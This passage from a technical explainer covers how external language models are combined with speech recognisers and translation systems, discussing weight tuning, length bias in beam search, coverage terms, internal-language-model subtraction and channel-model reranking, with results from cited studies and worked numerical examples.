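A mismatched external model can also make almost no difference. Cabrera, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Language Model Fusion for Streaming End to End Speech Recognition*, added language models to Google recognisers for Norwegian, Greek and Sinhala. The Sinhala model, whose text came mostly from sources other than transcribed speech, predicted the test searches much worse, with a log perplexity of 11.92 against 6.64 for Norwegian and 6.75 for Greek. Shallow fusion reduced the Sinhala word error rate only from 69.4% to 69.3%. The recogniser was trained on just 160 hours of speech, and it made so many errors that there may have been little any language model could repair.

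Tuning λ to a low value can protect against a bad match, but only in the domain used for tuning. Herold and colleagues found that the best weights were specific to a domain and had to be retuned for a new one.

### Published outputs with and without a language model

Kurosawa and Komachi (2019), in *Dynamic Fusion*, show paired outputs from systems that translate English scientific abstracts into Japanese. One English sentence describes a magnetic field applied perpendicular to a tube's axis, or parallel to it and against the flow. A system without a language model kept the tube axis but wrote only "flow", losing the fact that the field ran against it. A system with a language model wrote, in fluent Japanese, that the field was perpendicular or parallel, opposite to the flow. It left out the tube axis, so the reader cannot tell what the field is perpendicular to.

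The system that lost the axis used Simple Fusion, which builds the language model into the training of the translation model. It used the PreNorm variant, which adds the language model's log probabilities to the translation model's raw scores. The other variant, PostNorm, turns the raw scores into probabilities first and then multiplies them by the language model's probabilities.

PostNorm made a different kind of error in a sentence about computing a "dose rate". It replaced the Japanese word for a radiation dose with a word that Kurosawa and Komachi translate as "capacity" and that usually means a dose of medicine. In another sentence it changed "pair density" to "logarithmic density". The Japanese words for *pair* and *logarithm* start with the same character, which may be why PostNorm produced the more familiar technical term.

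The dose sentence has another problem, which Kurosawa and Komachi do not discuss. Its subject is DERS, the system that does the computing, and every machine translation left it out. Without a language model, the output was "responses corresponding to these changes can calculate new dose rates", which is odd enough to make a reader suspicious. With PreNorm, the output was a natural sentence about new dose rates being calculable in response to the changes, which gives no hint that the name is missing.

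The language model also corrected errors of meaning. In the pair-density sentence, the plain system reversed cause and effect, so that the density affected the deformation. Both variants of Simple Fusion corrected this, though PostNorm also changed the quantity affected. In another sentence, the English source misspelled "temperature" as "temperture", and the plain system dropped the whole phrase about temperature and pressure. PreNorm restored it. Guessing from context worked because temperature is likely to appear with pressure in a scientific abstract. The same guess would have been wrong if the strange word had been an unusual term instead of a typing error.

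Kurosawa and Komachi's own method, Dynamic Fusion, lets the language model's influence vary from word to word. At each step the translation model computes an attention weight for every word in the vocabulary, and the language model's probability for that word scales its contribution. A final layer combines the sum of these contributions with the translation model's state. Judging by the size of its parameters, that layer learned to weight the translation model about twice as heavily as the language model. Dynamic Fusion kept both the tube axis and the direction against the flow, and it scored 33.22 BLEU against 32.35 for the plain system. PreNorm and PostNorm also scored slightly above the plain system, at 32.69 and 32.43, despite the losses described above.

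These pairs show that a system with a language model can be more fluent and less adequate on a given sentence, but not how often this happens. They also do not isolate the effect of a heavy weight, because the language model took part in training, there was no λ to raise, and the plain system was a separately trained network that made its own mistakes.

Most other published pairs show the language model correcting an error. Stahlberg and colleagues give examples from Estonian, again with PreNorm, and Cabrera and colleagues give two from Greek voice searches, written in Latin letters.

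| Meaning of the source | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian text: police arrested four members of the Kemerovo group | "four kemerovo groups were held" | "Four Kemerovo group members were held" |
| Estonian text: years later, he still lives in fear | "for years, he still lives in fear" | "many years later he still lives in fear" |
| Greek speech: highest-security prisons in Andrianopolis | *ipsous tis Afstralias*, with Australia in place of security | *ipsistis asphalias*, "highest security" |
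| Greek speech: a Range Rover Sport that climbs stairs | *etsi re spor* | "Range Rover sport" |

The Range Rover example is an exception to the general tendency, since a rare name replaced ordinary Greek words. Cabrera and colleagues think the name appeared in the language model's training text, which included web and map searches, but not in the transcribed speech used to train the recogniser. They used cold fusion, which trains the recogniser together with a fixed language model and learns a gate that controls how much the language model contributes at each step. Cold fusion lowered the Greek word error rate from 14.5% to 14.0%, while shallow fusion lowered it to 14.4%.

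There seems to be no clean published example of a speech recogniser getting a rare word right without the language-model score and replacing it with a common one in the same recording when the score is added. The Nilsen case only illustrates the arithmetic. The closest evidence comes from counts, such as the slight rise in missed anatomical terms when the Hausa medical recogniser used shallow fusion.

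## Setting the weight and keeping the output complete

The overall word error rate improved in Ankeli and colleagues' study, and they detected the rise in missed anatomical terms only because they counted medical terms by category. Developers usually choose λ by an overall score like this, so the value that is best on average can still increase errors on some of the most important words. A larger λ also favours shorter outputs, so most systems need another term in the score to prevent dropped words.

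### Trying weights on held-out data

To tune λ, a developer sets aside a development set of recordings or sentences that none of the models trained on, with their correct transcripts or translations. The developer runs the system on the whole set with several values of λ, computes the WER or BLEU score for each, and keeps the value with the best score. They then run the system with that value on a separate test set and report the result. Tuning on the test set itself would partly fit λ to the quirks of that set and inflate the reported score.

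In reranking, trying another λ takes almost no extra computation, because each model scores every hypothesis once and the program only has to redo the sums. Shallow fusion needs a new search for every value, since λ affects which partial sentences the search keeps.

Ankeli and colleagues had only 25 medical sentences, so a single split would have left very little to test on. They divided the sentences into five groups of five. For each group, they tuned on the other 20 sentences, then transcribed the five with the settings fixed. They tried all 36 combinations of six values of λ, from 0.2 to 1.0, and six values of a reward for each output word. λ = 0.8 came out best for every group. All ten speakers recorded every sentence, so the results do not show how well the settings would work for a new voice.

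A third setting with six values would have meant 216 combinations. Trying random combinations avoids this growth. Tran, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission*, for that year's WMT, an annual translation competition. Their reranker added the log probabilities of the main model, a channel model and a language model, with separate weights on the last two, and also had a length penalty. Tran and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of these three settings, each between 0 and 2, and kept the one that did best on the development set.

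Reranking raised BLEU by an average of 0.5 points for translation into English and 0.2 points for translation out of English. Replacing punctuation marks with those usual in the target language, such as German quotation marks, added 1.7 points for translation out of English. Tran and colleagues think the punctuation step probably improved little besides the BLEU score. Choosing weights to maximize BLEU can also raise the score without improving the translations.

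For the same competition, Subramanian, Hrinchuk and colleagues (2021), in *NVIDIA NeMo's Neural Machine Translation Systems*, reranked 15 candidates per sentence and gave the channel model and the language model one shared weight. Values between 0.5 and 0.7 worked well. In shallow fusion, which used a language model but no channel model, the useful range was only 0.05 to 0.1. The channel model may explain part of this difference by offsetting the language model's bias towards common wording, though the two methods also differ in other ways. In their comparisons, shallow fusion added 0.1 or 0.2 BLEU points, and reranking added between 0.3 and 0.8.

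Herold and colleagues had to retune their translation weights for each new domain, and the same holds for speech. In *An Empirical Study of Language Model Integration for Transducer based Speech Recognition*, Zheng, An and colleagues (2022) tuned λ together with a reward for each output token. They fixed one setting while narrowing the range of the other by repeated halving, then swapped, and stopped when no change helped. If the best value lay at the edge of the range, they widened it. For a recogniser trained on WenetSpeech, a collection of Chinese recordings, the best λ was 0.25 on similar recordings. For the same recogniser on AISHELL-1, another Chinese collection, the best λ was 0.5 with a language model trained for that domain, and the best reward fell from 3.1 nats per character to 1.4.

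Older statistical translation systems combined so many scores that a grid search over all the weights was impractical. Och (2003) offered a more efficient method in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) explain how it works for n-best lists in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*.

If λ is the only weight, a hypothesis's total score plotted against λ is a straight line. Its height at λ = 0 is the main model's log probability, and its slope is the language model's log probability. At any λ, the system outputs the hypothesis whose line is highest. The output can change only where two lines cross, and each crossing is a flip point, M / L, like the one in the Nilsen example. Between neighbouring crossings, the output and its number of errors stay the same.

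A program can therefore find the best λ for a set of lists exactly by computing the crossings for every sentence, adding up the errors in each interval and picking a value from the interval with the fewest. If the development set held only the "tax on fuel" and Nilsen recordings, the program would count one error below 0.08, none between 0.08 and 0.43, and one above 0.43. After the program picks a weight, the system uses it to translate the development set again, adds any new hypotheses to the lists, and repeats until the lists stop changing. When there are several weights, the program adjusts them along one line at a time.

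The result is still a minimum of total errors, in which every word counts the same.

### What a lower error rate can hide

Take an invented development set of 1,000 words, 30 of which are rare names. Raising λ changes the errors as follows:

| | Lower λ | Higher λ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 970 ordinary words | 60 (6.2%) | 45 (4.6%) |
| Errors in the 30 rare names | 3 (10%) | 9 (30%) |
| Word error rate | 6.3% | 5.4% |

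A tuning program would choose the higher λ, because that setting removes 15 ordinary errors and adds only six wrong names. But a reader who needs to know who lodged the appeal would find a wrong name three times as often.

Tuning on WER would still select the higher λ if it added 14 wrong names instead of 6, leaving 17 of the 30 names wrong. The better choice depends on k, the number of ordinary errors that one wrong name counts for. The weighted error total is 60 + 3k at the lower λ and 45 + 9k at the higher one. These are equal at k = 2.5, so the lower λ is better if a wrong name is more than two and a half times as bad as an ordinary error.

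Published results also show that rare-word accuracy can improve when overall accuracy does not. In *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* (2025), a large language model corrected a recogniser's transcripts of Japanese speech. The share of rare words it got right rose from 44.5% to 47.5%, while the character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters, went from 15.5% to 15.6%. When the correcting model also received the sounds in phonetic notation, it overfitted to rare words. It recovered many of them, but the overall error rates got worse, especially in Japanese.

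*Listen to the Latents* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate for named entities, such as people and places, alongside the WER. Its method of using a large language model during recognition lowered the named-entity error rate but left the WER about the same as with ordinary beam search, so the WER alone would have shown little benefit.

The choice of language model can depend on the measure. In Ankeli and colleagues' tests, the model trained on health articles had the lower WER, but the general model missed slightly fewer medical terms (23.80% against 24.18%). That gap is only three mentions out of 790, which is too small to show which model is better for medicine.

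A developer can look for damage that doesn't show in an overall score by running the system at several values of λ and plotting output length and separate error counts for names, numbers and negations. A dropped *not* counts as only one error in the WER but reverses the meaning of a sentence. The counts for names and numbers should include the ones the system wrote where they didn't belong as well as the ones it missed. Otherwise, a system could score well by writing "Nilsen" wherever a similar name occurs. Output length is the number of words in the output divided by the number in the reference. If this ratio falls as λ rises, the system is probably dropping words.

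The development set has to contain enough examples of each kind of item, such as names. With only 30 names, a single error changes the error rate by 3.3 percentage points. The set should also resemble the material the system will process, because a language model that matches one domain may favor the wrong outputs in another.

### Why short outputs win

Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, built a speech recogniser that wrote its transcripts one character at a time and tested it on *Wall Street Journal* recordings. When they added a language model and searched with a wide beam, the recogniser often produced incomplete transcripts. They give the scores of five hypotheses for one recording, in which the speaker names Chase as Nigeria's registrar and adds that "the society is an independent organization hired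 to count votes". The last column below adds half of the language model's log probability, because their typical weight was λ = 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Main model (total at λ = 0) | Language model | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript (15 words) | −34.5 | −108.5 | −88.75 |
| Correct, but with "in" instead of the first five words | −19.9 | −64.6 | −52.2 |
| "chase is nigeria's registrar" | −31.2 | −40.6 | −51.5 |
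| "chase's nature is register" | −20.3 | −37.8 | −39.2 |
| Empty transcript | −12.5 | −3.5 | −14.25 |

The empty transcript scores highest at both weights, and the correct one scores lowest. Without the language model, the empty transcript scores 22.0 nats above the correct one, so the main model already has the fault. The language model widens the gap by 10.5 nats for every 0.1 added to λ. At λ = 0.5 the gap is 74.5 nats, and the five hypotheses rank exactly from shortest to longest.

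Language-model scores favor short hypotheses because each added token can only lower the total log-probability. Each word of the correct transcript lowered its score by about 7 nats, and a shorter hypothesis avoids that reduction for every word it leaves out.

The main model scores the output against the recording, so it should give the end marker a tiny probability until the transcript is complete. It gave the empty transcript a probability of about 1 in 270,000. This was still far too high, because the correct transcript's log-probability fell by an average of 0.36 nats for each of its 96 characters, which made it much less probable than the empty one.

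Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, compare this to setting a budget. Before writing anything, a translation model has to give some probability to stopping at once, and a full translation can have the best score only if it is more probable than that. In their example, "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", the empty translation scored −10.1, and the correct translation's score fell below that by its third token. To prevent this, the model would have had to predict at the start how improbable the whole sentence would be.

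They attribute the problem to label bias, which Klein and Manning looked for in part-of-speech tagging. Suppose a simple word-by-word system translates the French *un hélicoptère*. After *a*, it can continue with *helicopter*, *chopper* or *whirlybird*, but after *an*, only with *autogyro*. If, to use invented numbers, *a* has a probability of 0.6 and *an* 0.4, and the three nouns are equally likely after *a*, then "a helicopter" gets 0.2 and "an autogyro" gets 0.4. A partial translation with fewer possible continuations therefore has an advantage. The end marker is the extreme case, because nothing can follow it and lower the score further.

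Ordinary beam search hides much of this because it discards the empty translation in the first step. In the rowing example, 621 other openings scored higher than stopping at once, so only a very wide beam would have kept the empty translation. Murray and Chiang's Russian-to-English system had a BLEU score of 24.9 with a beam of 10, but only 3.7 with a beam of 1,000, where 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also shows BLEU for English-to-German translation peaking at a beam of 10, then falling as the outputs become shorter than the references.

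Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the best-scoring translation among all possible ones, without the limits of beam search. Extending a sentence never raises its score, so their program could abandon any partial sentence that scored below the best complete one found so far. Even without an external language model, the best-scoring German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. With their stronger model, it was empty for 25.8%.

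The exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, while a beam of 10 scored 30.3, even though the beam missed the model's highest-scoring output for 57.7% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". By the test that IBM's researchers used in 1990 to tell search faults from scoring faults, the fault here is in the scoring.

### Length rewards, limits on ending and the coverage term

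The simplest correction, length normalisation, divides a hypothesis's log probability by its number of tokens, so the ranking uses the average log probability per token. Google's translation system used an adjustable version that divides by ((5 + m)/6)^α, where m is the length and α sets the strength of the correction. Another correction, the word reward, adds a constant γ to the score for each output word.

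In Chorowski and Jaitly's example, length normalisation rules out the empty transcript but still ranks a transcript missing its opening above the correct one. At λ = 0.5, with the end marker counted as a word, the correct transcript scores −88.75/16 = −5.5, the empty one −14.25, and the one missing its opening −52.2/12 = −4.35. Counting characters instead of words gives the same winner.

With a word reward, the correct transcript outscores the empty one if the reward exceeds 74.5/15, or about 5.0 nats per word. The transcript without its opening is only four words shorter than the correct one, so outscoring it takes a reward of more than 36.55/4, or about 9.1 nats per word. With a reward that high, inserting any word that lowers the rest of the score by less than 9.1 nats would raise the total, even if nobody said that word.

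In Murray and Chiang's translation tests, both corrections worked well on average. With a beam of 1,000, length normalisation raised the Russian-to-English system's score from 3.7 BLEU to 25.3, and a word reward raised it to 25.7. They tuned the reward, γ, on about 1,000 sentences with a program that raised it when the outputs were shorter than the references and lowered it when they were longer. With a beam of 10, the reward settled at 1.20 for French to English and 0.35 for English to French. It also changed with the beam width, so a developer has to retune it after changing the translation direction or the beam width.

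Getting the length right does not fix the score. When Stahlberg and Byrne forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the source, many of the best-scoring ones were 30% to 50% as long as the source. Length normalisation brought the average length close to that of the references, but exact search then reached 36.4 BLEU on about half of the test sentences, compared with 37.0 for a beam of 10 without normalisation.

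Chorowski and Jaitly compared three ways of preventing incomplete transcripts. One was to forbid the end marker unless its probability was within a set distance of the most probable character's. This stops a transcript from ending early, but it doesn't help if the recogniser skips words at the beginning or in the middle and then ends normally. It also proved insufficient with wide beams.

The other two changed the score, one by rewarding the transcript's length and the other by rewarding how much of the recording the transcript accounts for. For each character it writes, their attention-based recogniser distributes a total weight of 1 over short stretches of the recording, called frames. The second reward, called the coverage term, counts the frames whose accumulated weight exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, and the search adds γ times this count to the score. Once a frame passes the threshold,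 attending to it again adds nothing more, so the recogniser cannot raise its score by transcribing the same words repeatedly.

With their typical coverage weight of 1.5, the correct transcript has to cover about 50 more frames than the empty one to overcome its deficit of 74.5 nats at λ = 0.5. Their recogniser took a measurement every 10 milliseconds and then shortened the sequence eightfold, so each frame represents 80 milliseconds and 50 frames last about four seconds. The correct transcript should be able to cover that many, because it has 96 characters and the shortened sequence has roughly one frame per character.

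The correct transcript's lead over the one without the opening would be narrower. It needs to cover about 25 more frames than that transcript, and it has 30 more characters. A lower coverage weight or a higher λ could therefore still cause the opening to be dropped, which is another reason to tune the two together.

Both the length reward and the coverage term made wider beams useful again. The length reward led to more inserted words, as expected when each word adds to the score, and to a worse WER overall. A year later, Kannan and colleagues also chose a coverage term over a length reward because it is less prone to produce "babbling".

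Their version is smoother. It caps each frame's total attention at 0.5, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results. A frame that has received only 0.01 contributes −4.6, and a frame at the cap contributes −0.7. Below the cap, a frame lowers the score more the less attention it has received, and the effect is proportional to γ.

A coverage term helps only with omissions. It cannot distinguish "Nelson" from "Nilsen", because both account for the same stretch of sound. It also needs an attention-based recogniser, and the Hausa system doesn't use one, so Ankeli and colleagues relied on their word reward, trying values from −1.0 to 1.5.

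### When the main model is too sure

Chorowski and Jaitly had trouble balancing the terms because their main model was overconfident. The usual training loss is lowest when the network puts all of its probability on the correct character, so the network learns to make sharp predictions even where several characters would be reasonable. If it gives one character a probability of 0.999, every alternative scores at least 6.9 nats lower. At λ = 0.5, the language model's score for an alternative would have to be at least 13.8 nats higher to overturn that choice. Raising λ enough for the language model to correct such mistakes would also let it largely determine the output wherever the main model was less confident.

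Sharp predictions also harm the search, because homophones and other plausible alternatives score so low that they drop out of the beam before the language model can raise their ranking.

Chorowski and Jaitly measured this effect without retraining by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order, so greedy search produces the same transcript. Beam search found better transcripts as the temperature rose. However, flatter probabilities also reduce the score a transcript loses by ending early, and at high temperatures most errors were missing words. They had to restrict the use of the end marker to keep the transcripts complete.

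Label smoothing reduces overconfidence during training by giving the correct character slightly less than the full probability in the training target and spreading the rest over other characters. In one version, the correct character got 0.95, and the other characters shared 0.05 according to how common they are. In another, the correct character got 0.9, and the characters one or two places away in the transcript shared the remaining 0.1. Each immediate neighbour's target was about 0.036, only 3.2 nats below the correct character's in log probability.

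Without a language model, smoothing cut the test WER from 14.2% to 10.6% with the first version and 10.7% with the second. With a language model and the coverage term, smoothing cut the WER from 8.9% to 7.0% with the first version and 6.7% with the second. Adjusting the temperature after smoothing brought no further benefit.

Smoothing increases the penalty on long transcripts. If the network gives each correct character a probability of 0.9, a perfect 96-character transcript has a negative log-probability of about 10 nats, compared with 0.1 nats at 0.999. Chorowski and Jaitly suspect that this penalty is useful because it offsets the length reward. Earlier researchers had found that length rewards made recognisers loop over parts of the recording, but this did not happen in Chorowski and Jaitly's tests with smoothing.

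### Length preferences in learned metrics

Translation developers increasingly rerank with learned metrics, which are neural models trained on human ratings of translations. Some score a translation against its source without a reference translation. Learned metrics do not add up the log probabilities of words, so they have no built-in bias toward short sentences, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Penalizing Length* that some mildly favour them.

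They collected 1,759 pairs of translations of the same source that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. A scorer without a length preference would choose the shorter translation half of the time. MetricX-24 chose it in 56.4% of cases for translation out of English and 51.9% into English. The figures for CometKiwi were 50.4% and 60.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model that they prompted to mark translation errors, chose the shorter translation in only 40.6% and 42.2% of cases.

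Both members of each pair conveyed the same content, so these preferences are between concise and wordy phrasing, and the results might differ for a translation that omits a clause. The preferences are also far weaker than the 74.5 nats in Chorowski and Jaitly's example, but they could still affect a choice between close candidates.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept adding correct sentences to an error-free translation and its source. With five segments instead of one, MetricX-24's score fell by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language. They traced the drop to the metric's training data, which contains few long translations without errors, and removed most of the effect by adjusting for length during training.

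## Scoring methods that bring the source back in

A length reward or a coverage term can keep a transcript complete, but Ms Nilsen's name would still lose because the total score counts the preference for common wording twice. The most direct remedy is to subtract one of the two counts.

### Subtracting the internal language model

Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

log p(y|x) − log p_int(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

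The last term is the same for every hypothesis. If developers knew the internal language model exactly, they could subtract it and keep a pure measure of how well each hypothesis fits the source. In practice they subtract an estimate, with a weight of its own, here μ (mu):

score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ log p_LM(y) − μ log p_int(y)

With μ = 0 this is ordinary shallow fusion.

In the Nilsen example, the main model favours Nilsen by 20 to 1, the external language model favours Nelson by 1,000 to 1, and the internal one favours Nelson by 500 to 1. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0, Nelson wins by 1.6 to 1. Raising μ to 0.5 adds half of ln 500, or 3.1 nats, to Nilsen's score. Nilsen's margin becomes 3.0 − 3.45 + 3.1 = 2.65 nats, a win by about 14 to 1.

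When the two weights are equal, only the difference between the language models' preferences affects the choice, and here that is 2 to 1. Nelson would not win until both weights reached 4.3, compared with 0.43 without the subtraction. The subtraction protects Nilsen less when the language models differ more. If the internal model favoured Nelson by only 5 to 1, and the main model still favoured Nilsen by 20 to 1, Nelson would win once both weights reached 0.57.

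The density ratio method estimates the internal language model by training a separate language model on the transcripts of the recogniser's training recordings. It assumes that the old and new domains sound alike and differ only in wording. McDermott and colleagues trained the recogniser on 190,000 hours of YouTube audio and the external language model on the text of 21 million voice searches. They tested on voice searches, and the table gives each kind of error as a percentage of the words spoken.

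| Kind of error | Recogniser alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio, equal weights | Density ratio, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Added words | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Wrong words | 9.6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| All errors (WER) | 17.5 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |

Shallow fusion lowered the total error rate but made the recogniser drop more words, which the density ratio method did not do. With the density ratio method, an extra word lowers the external language model's score, but it also lowers the score being subtracted, so much of the penalty on length cancels. The tuned length rewards fit this explanation. Shallow fusion needed a reward of 0.6 per token, while the density ratio method worked best with a small penalty of 0.1 or 0.3.

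The density-ratio method is also less sensitive to its weights than shallow fusion. On the development set, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.45 in shallow fusion, with the length reward held at 0.5, increased the error rate from 14.8% to 16.6%. Raising both density-ratio weights from 0.5 to 0.7 increased it only from 13.1% to 13.5%. A developer who tunes on slightly unrepresentative recordings therefore loses less accuracy with the density-ratio method.

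McDermott and colleagues reached 12.5% without training the recogniser on any voice-search recordings. They trained the external language model on transcripts of voice searches and tuned the weights on about 8 hours of transcribed recordings. Fine-tuning the recogniser on 10 hours of voice searches, without any language model, also gave 12.5%. With 21,000 hours, the recogniser alone reached 7.8%, and the density ratio method lowered that only to 7.4%.

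McDermott and colleagues point out that both weights would be 1 if their assumptions held exactly, but the best setting was 0.6 for the added language model and 0.5 for the subtracted one. They suspect that the recogniser's internal language model is cruder than the separate network they used to approximate it.

Meng and colleagues tested that more directly with internal language model estimation, which uses the recogniser itself as the estimate. One of their two recognisers was a transducer, in which one part of the network processes the audio, another processes the words written so far, and a third combines them. They set the audio's contribution to zero, so the output depended only on the preceding words. In the other, an attention-based recogniser, they zeroed the summary of the recording that the decoder uses at each step. The procedure gives the true internal language model only if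 the network combines the audio and text contributions roughly by addition, so it too is an approximation.

The transducer's internal language model had a perplexity of 99.4 and the attention-based recogniser's had 796.7, while a separate language model trained on the same transcripts had 30.1. Guessing evenly among the roughly 4,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 4,000. So both recognisers had learned something about which sentences are likely, but much less than the separate model, whose score the density ratio method subtracts.

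The transducer's word error rates, in percent, were:

| Test recordings | Recogniser alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (new domain) | 8.97 | 7.53 | 6.74 | 6.36 |
| Dictation (familiar) | 16.16 | 15.77 | 15.64 | 14.70 |
| Meetings (familiar) | 20.64 | 20.47 | 20.60 | 19.97 |

On dictation, the tuned weight of the external language model was only 0.03 in shallow fusion. It rose to 0.26 when the internal model's score was subtracted, which suggests that double counting had kept it low. Internal estimation also uses fewer parameters than the density ratio method (134 million against 191 million) because it doesn't need a second language model.

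Zheng and colleagues found less to gain when the test speech came from the training domain. On English audiobooks, with a recogniser trained on audiobooks, shallow fusion had a WER of 3.04% and internal estimation 2.99%, averaged over the development and test sets. On Chinese recordings from the training domain, tuning set the density ratio's subtraction weight to zero, which made the method identical to shallow fusion. They concluded that shallow fusion is good enough when the domain does not change.

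They also tried a much simpler estimate, based only on how often pairs of tokens occur next to each other in the transcripts. They kept the 20,000 most frequent pairs, which made a model of about 250 kilobytes. When they moved a Chinese recogniser to a new collection, this model gave a character error rate of 5.33% on the test set, against 5.56% for shallow fusion, 5.55% for internal estimation and 5.65% for the density ratio method. On English talks, the density ratio method was slightly better than the small model (9.85% against 9.97%). The small model did about as well as more sophisticated ones, as one would expect if the recogniser's own bias towards certain token sequences is crude.

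Recognisers built on large language models also gain little from the subtraction, judging by the results of Futami and Kawahara. On earnings calls, the density ratio method had a word error rate of 9.0%, and shallow fusion had 9.1%. The extra language model added a billion parameters and raised the computing time from 0.49 to 0.56 seconds per second of audio. In a Japanese test on academic talks, with a recogniser trained on everyday speeches, the character error rate fell from 12.8% to 12.5%.

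Subtraction can also increase the benefit of improving the external model. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) fits a line to the logarithms of perplexity and word error rate for an attention-based recogniser. Where the external model was stronger than the internal one, the slope was 0.19 without subtraction and 0.29 with it, so halving the external model's perplexity would cut word errors by about 12% and 18% respectively. When the external model's perplexity was above about 110, the internal model's own perplexity, the slope was near zero, so improving the external model hardly helped.

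These are all overall error rates. The arithmetic implies that subtraction protects a name like Nilsen, but confirming this would require counting errors on names separately.

Subtraction at moderate weights also does little about explaining away. When the speaker in the earlier example says "ladies and children first", the main model gives "gentlemen" a probability of 0.99 and "children" 0.01. Suppose that without the audio it would have given "children" 0.001, so the sound has raised the word's probability tenfold. At μ = 0.5, "children" scores −4.6 + 3.45 = −1.15 nats and "gentlemen" scores almost exactly zero, so the wrong word still scores higher. At μ = 1, "children" would score +2.3 and be chosen.

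Full subtraction rewards noise. A nonsensical word with a probability of one in a million under the internal model and one in 100,000 under the main model would get the same 2.3 nats. That may be one reason tuned values of μ stay low, at 0.5 for McDermott and colleagues and between 0.03 and 0.20 for Meng and colleagues' estimate.

### Adding a channel model

A channel model scores the source given the output, so it does not have to be recovered by subtraction from a model that was too ready to ignore the source. In translation it is easy to get, because the sentence pairs that teach a system to translate German into English also teach another one to translate English into German. Yee and colleagues used an ordinary translation network, trained in the reverse direction, and ranked complete hypotheses by

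score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ₁ log p(x|y) + λ₂ log p_LM(y)

A single shared weight worked about as well as separately tuned λ₁ and λ₂. The formula keeps the main model, unlike the original noisy channel, which scored outputs with only the channel model and language model.

Adding a channel-model score can correct an omission, as in this invented example. Two candidate translations of "Llegó la bruja verde" are "The green witch arrived" and "The witch arrived". The main model scores the full version 2 nats higher. The language model scores the shorter one 6 nats higher, because it has one word fewer and "green witch" is an uncommon phrase. With the language model weighted at 0.5, the shorter version leads by 1 nat. A channel model given only "The witch arrived" has to predict *verde* when nothing in the English suggests it, so it might score the full version 5 nats higher. Adding that score at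 the same weight puts the full version ahead by 1.5 nats.

Yee and colleagues reranked lists of 50 hypotheses, and their BLEU scores on three test sets were:

| Direction | Main model | With language model | With channel model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 34.5 | 36.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| English to German | 28.4 | 29.4 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Chinese to English | 24.4 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 25.6 |

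For German to English, the language model alone added 1.5 points and the channel model alone 0.6, but together they added 3.2. The other two directions show the same pattern. A likely reason is that the channel model removes fluent but unfaithful candidates that the language model would score highly, which makes the language model's scores more useful for choosing among the rest.

Longer lists increase the difference. On the 2016 German-to-English test set, going from 5 candidates to 100 raised BLEU from 40.8 to 43.2 with both models, but only from 40.0 to 40.7 with the language model alone. A longer list contains more good translations, but also more bad ones that read well.

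Some of the gain would come from any additional model. Yee and colleagues tested this by replacing the channel model with a second translation model that writes its output from right to left. With the language model, this replacement scored 36.8 for German to English, compared with 37.7 for the channel model, and the two were only 0.2 points apart for Chinese to English. Scoring the source therefore accounts for less of the gain than it appears to in the table.

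These are all BLEU scores, so they do not show whether the channel model restored lost content or only picked wording closer to the reference. Yee and colleagues did not have people rate adequacy.

The channel model is much less convenient to use during the search because it has to score the whole source again for every possible next word. Yee and colleagues therefore used the main model to propose ten continuations for each of five partial translations, and scored only those fifty with the channel model. This reached 36.2 BLEU, 1.5 points below reranking. They also found that the channel model needs most of the translation before its scores become reliable, which makes sense because half a translation cannot account for the whole source.

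Adding a channel model can take considerable computing time. In *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, translating a German test set took 20 seconds with the main model alone, 44 seconds with a language model added and 550 seconds with a full-sized channel model as well. Shrinking the channel model removed most of the extra time. The smallest one had 2.7 million parameters instead of 283 million and scored only 10.0 BLEU when translating on its own, yet the system that used it took 56 seconds and scored 40.2. The score was 39.7 with the language model but no channel model, and 40.5 with the full-sized channel model.

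So a channel model that can barely translate delivered more than half of the improvement. This supports the idea that it helps mainly by rejecting outputs that have drifted from the source, because detecting drift should be much easier than translating well.

### What human raters found outside the training domain

Drift is worst when the source is unlike anything in the training data. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on medical text and tested it on software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Quran. The system translated one subtitle, which means "But be subtle about it", as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a reference to section 5.2.

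One of the three, who did not know which system had produced which output, rated 100 sentences per domain for adequacy and fluency. On medical text, 2% of the neural system's translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent. On the other domains, the average was 35% for the neural system and 4% for an older statistical system, although the two had almost the same average BLEU score on these domains (11.7 and 11.8). The statistical system's search had to account for every part of the source sentence, and its bad translations were in broken English, which made them easier to notice than the neural system's fluent ones.

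The neural system had no external language model, so its fluent errors came from patterns it had learned itself. In another example, where a legal sentence gave production in Turkey as 1.3% of Chinese production, the system wrote "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Chinese hamster ovary cells are a standard tool for making medicines, so in medical text *Chinese* is often followed by *hamster*.

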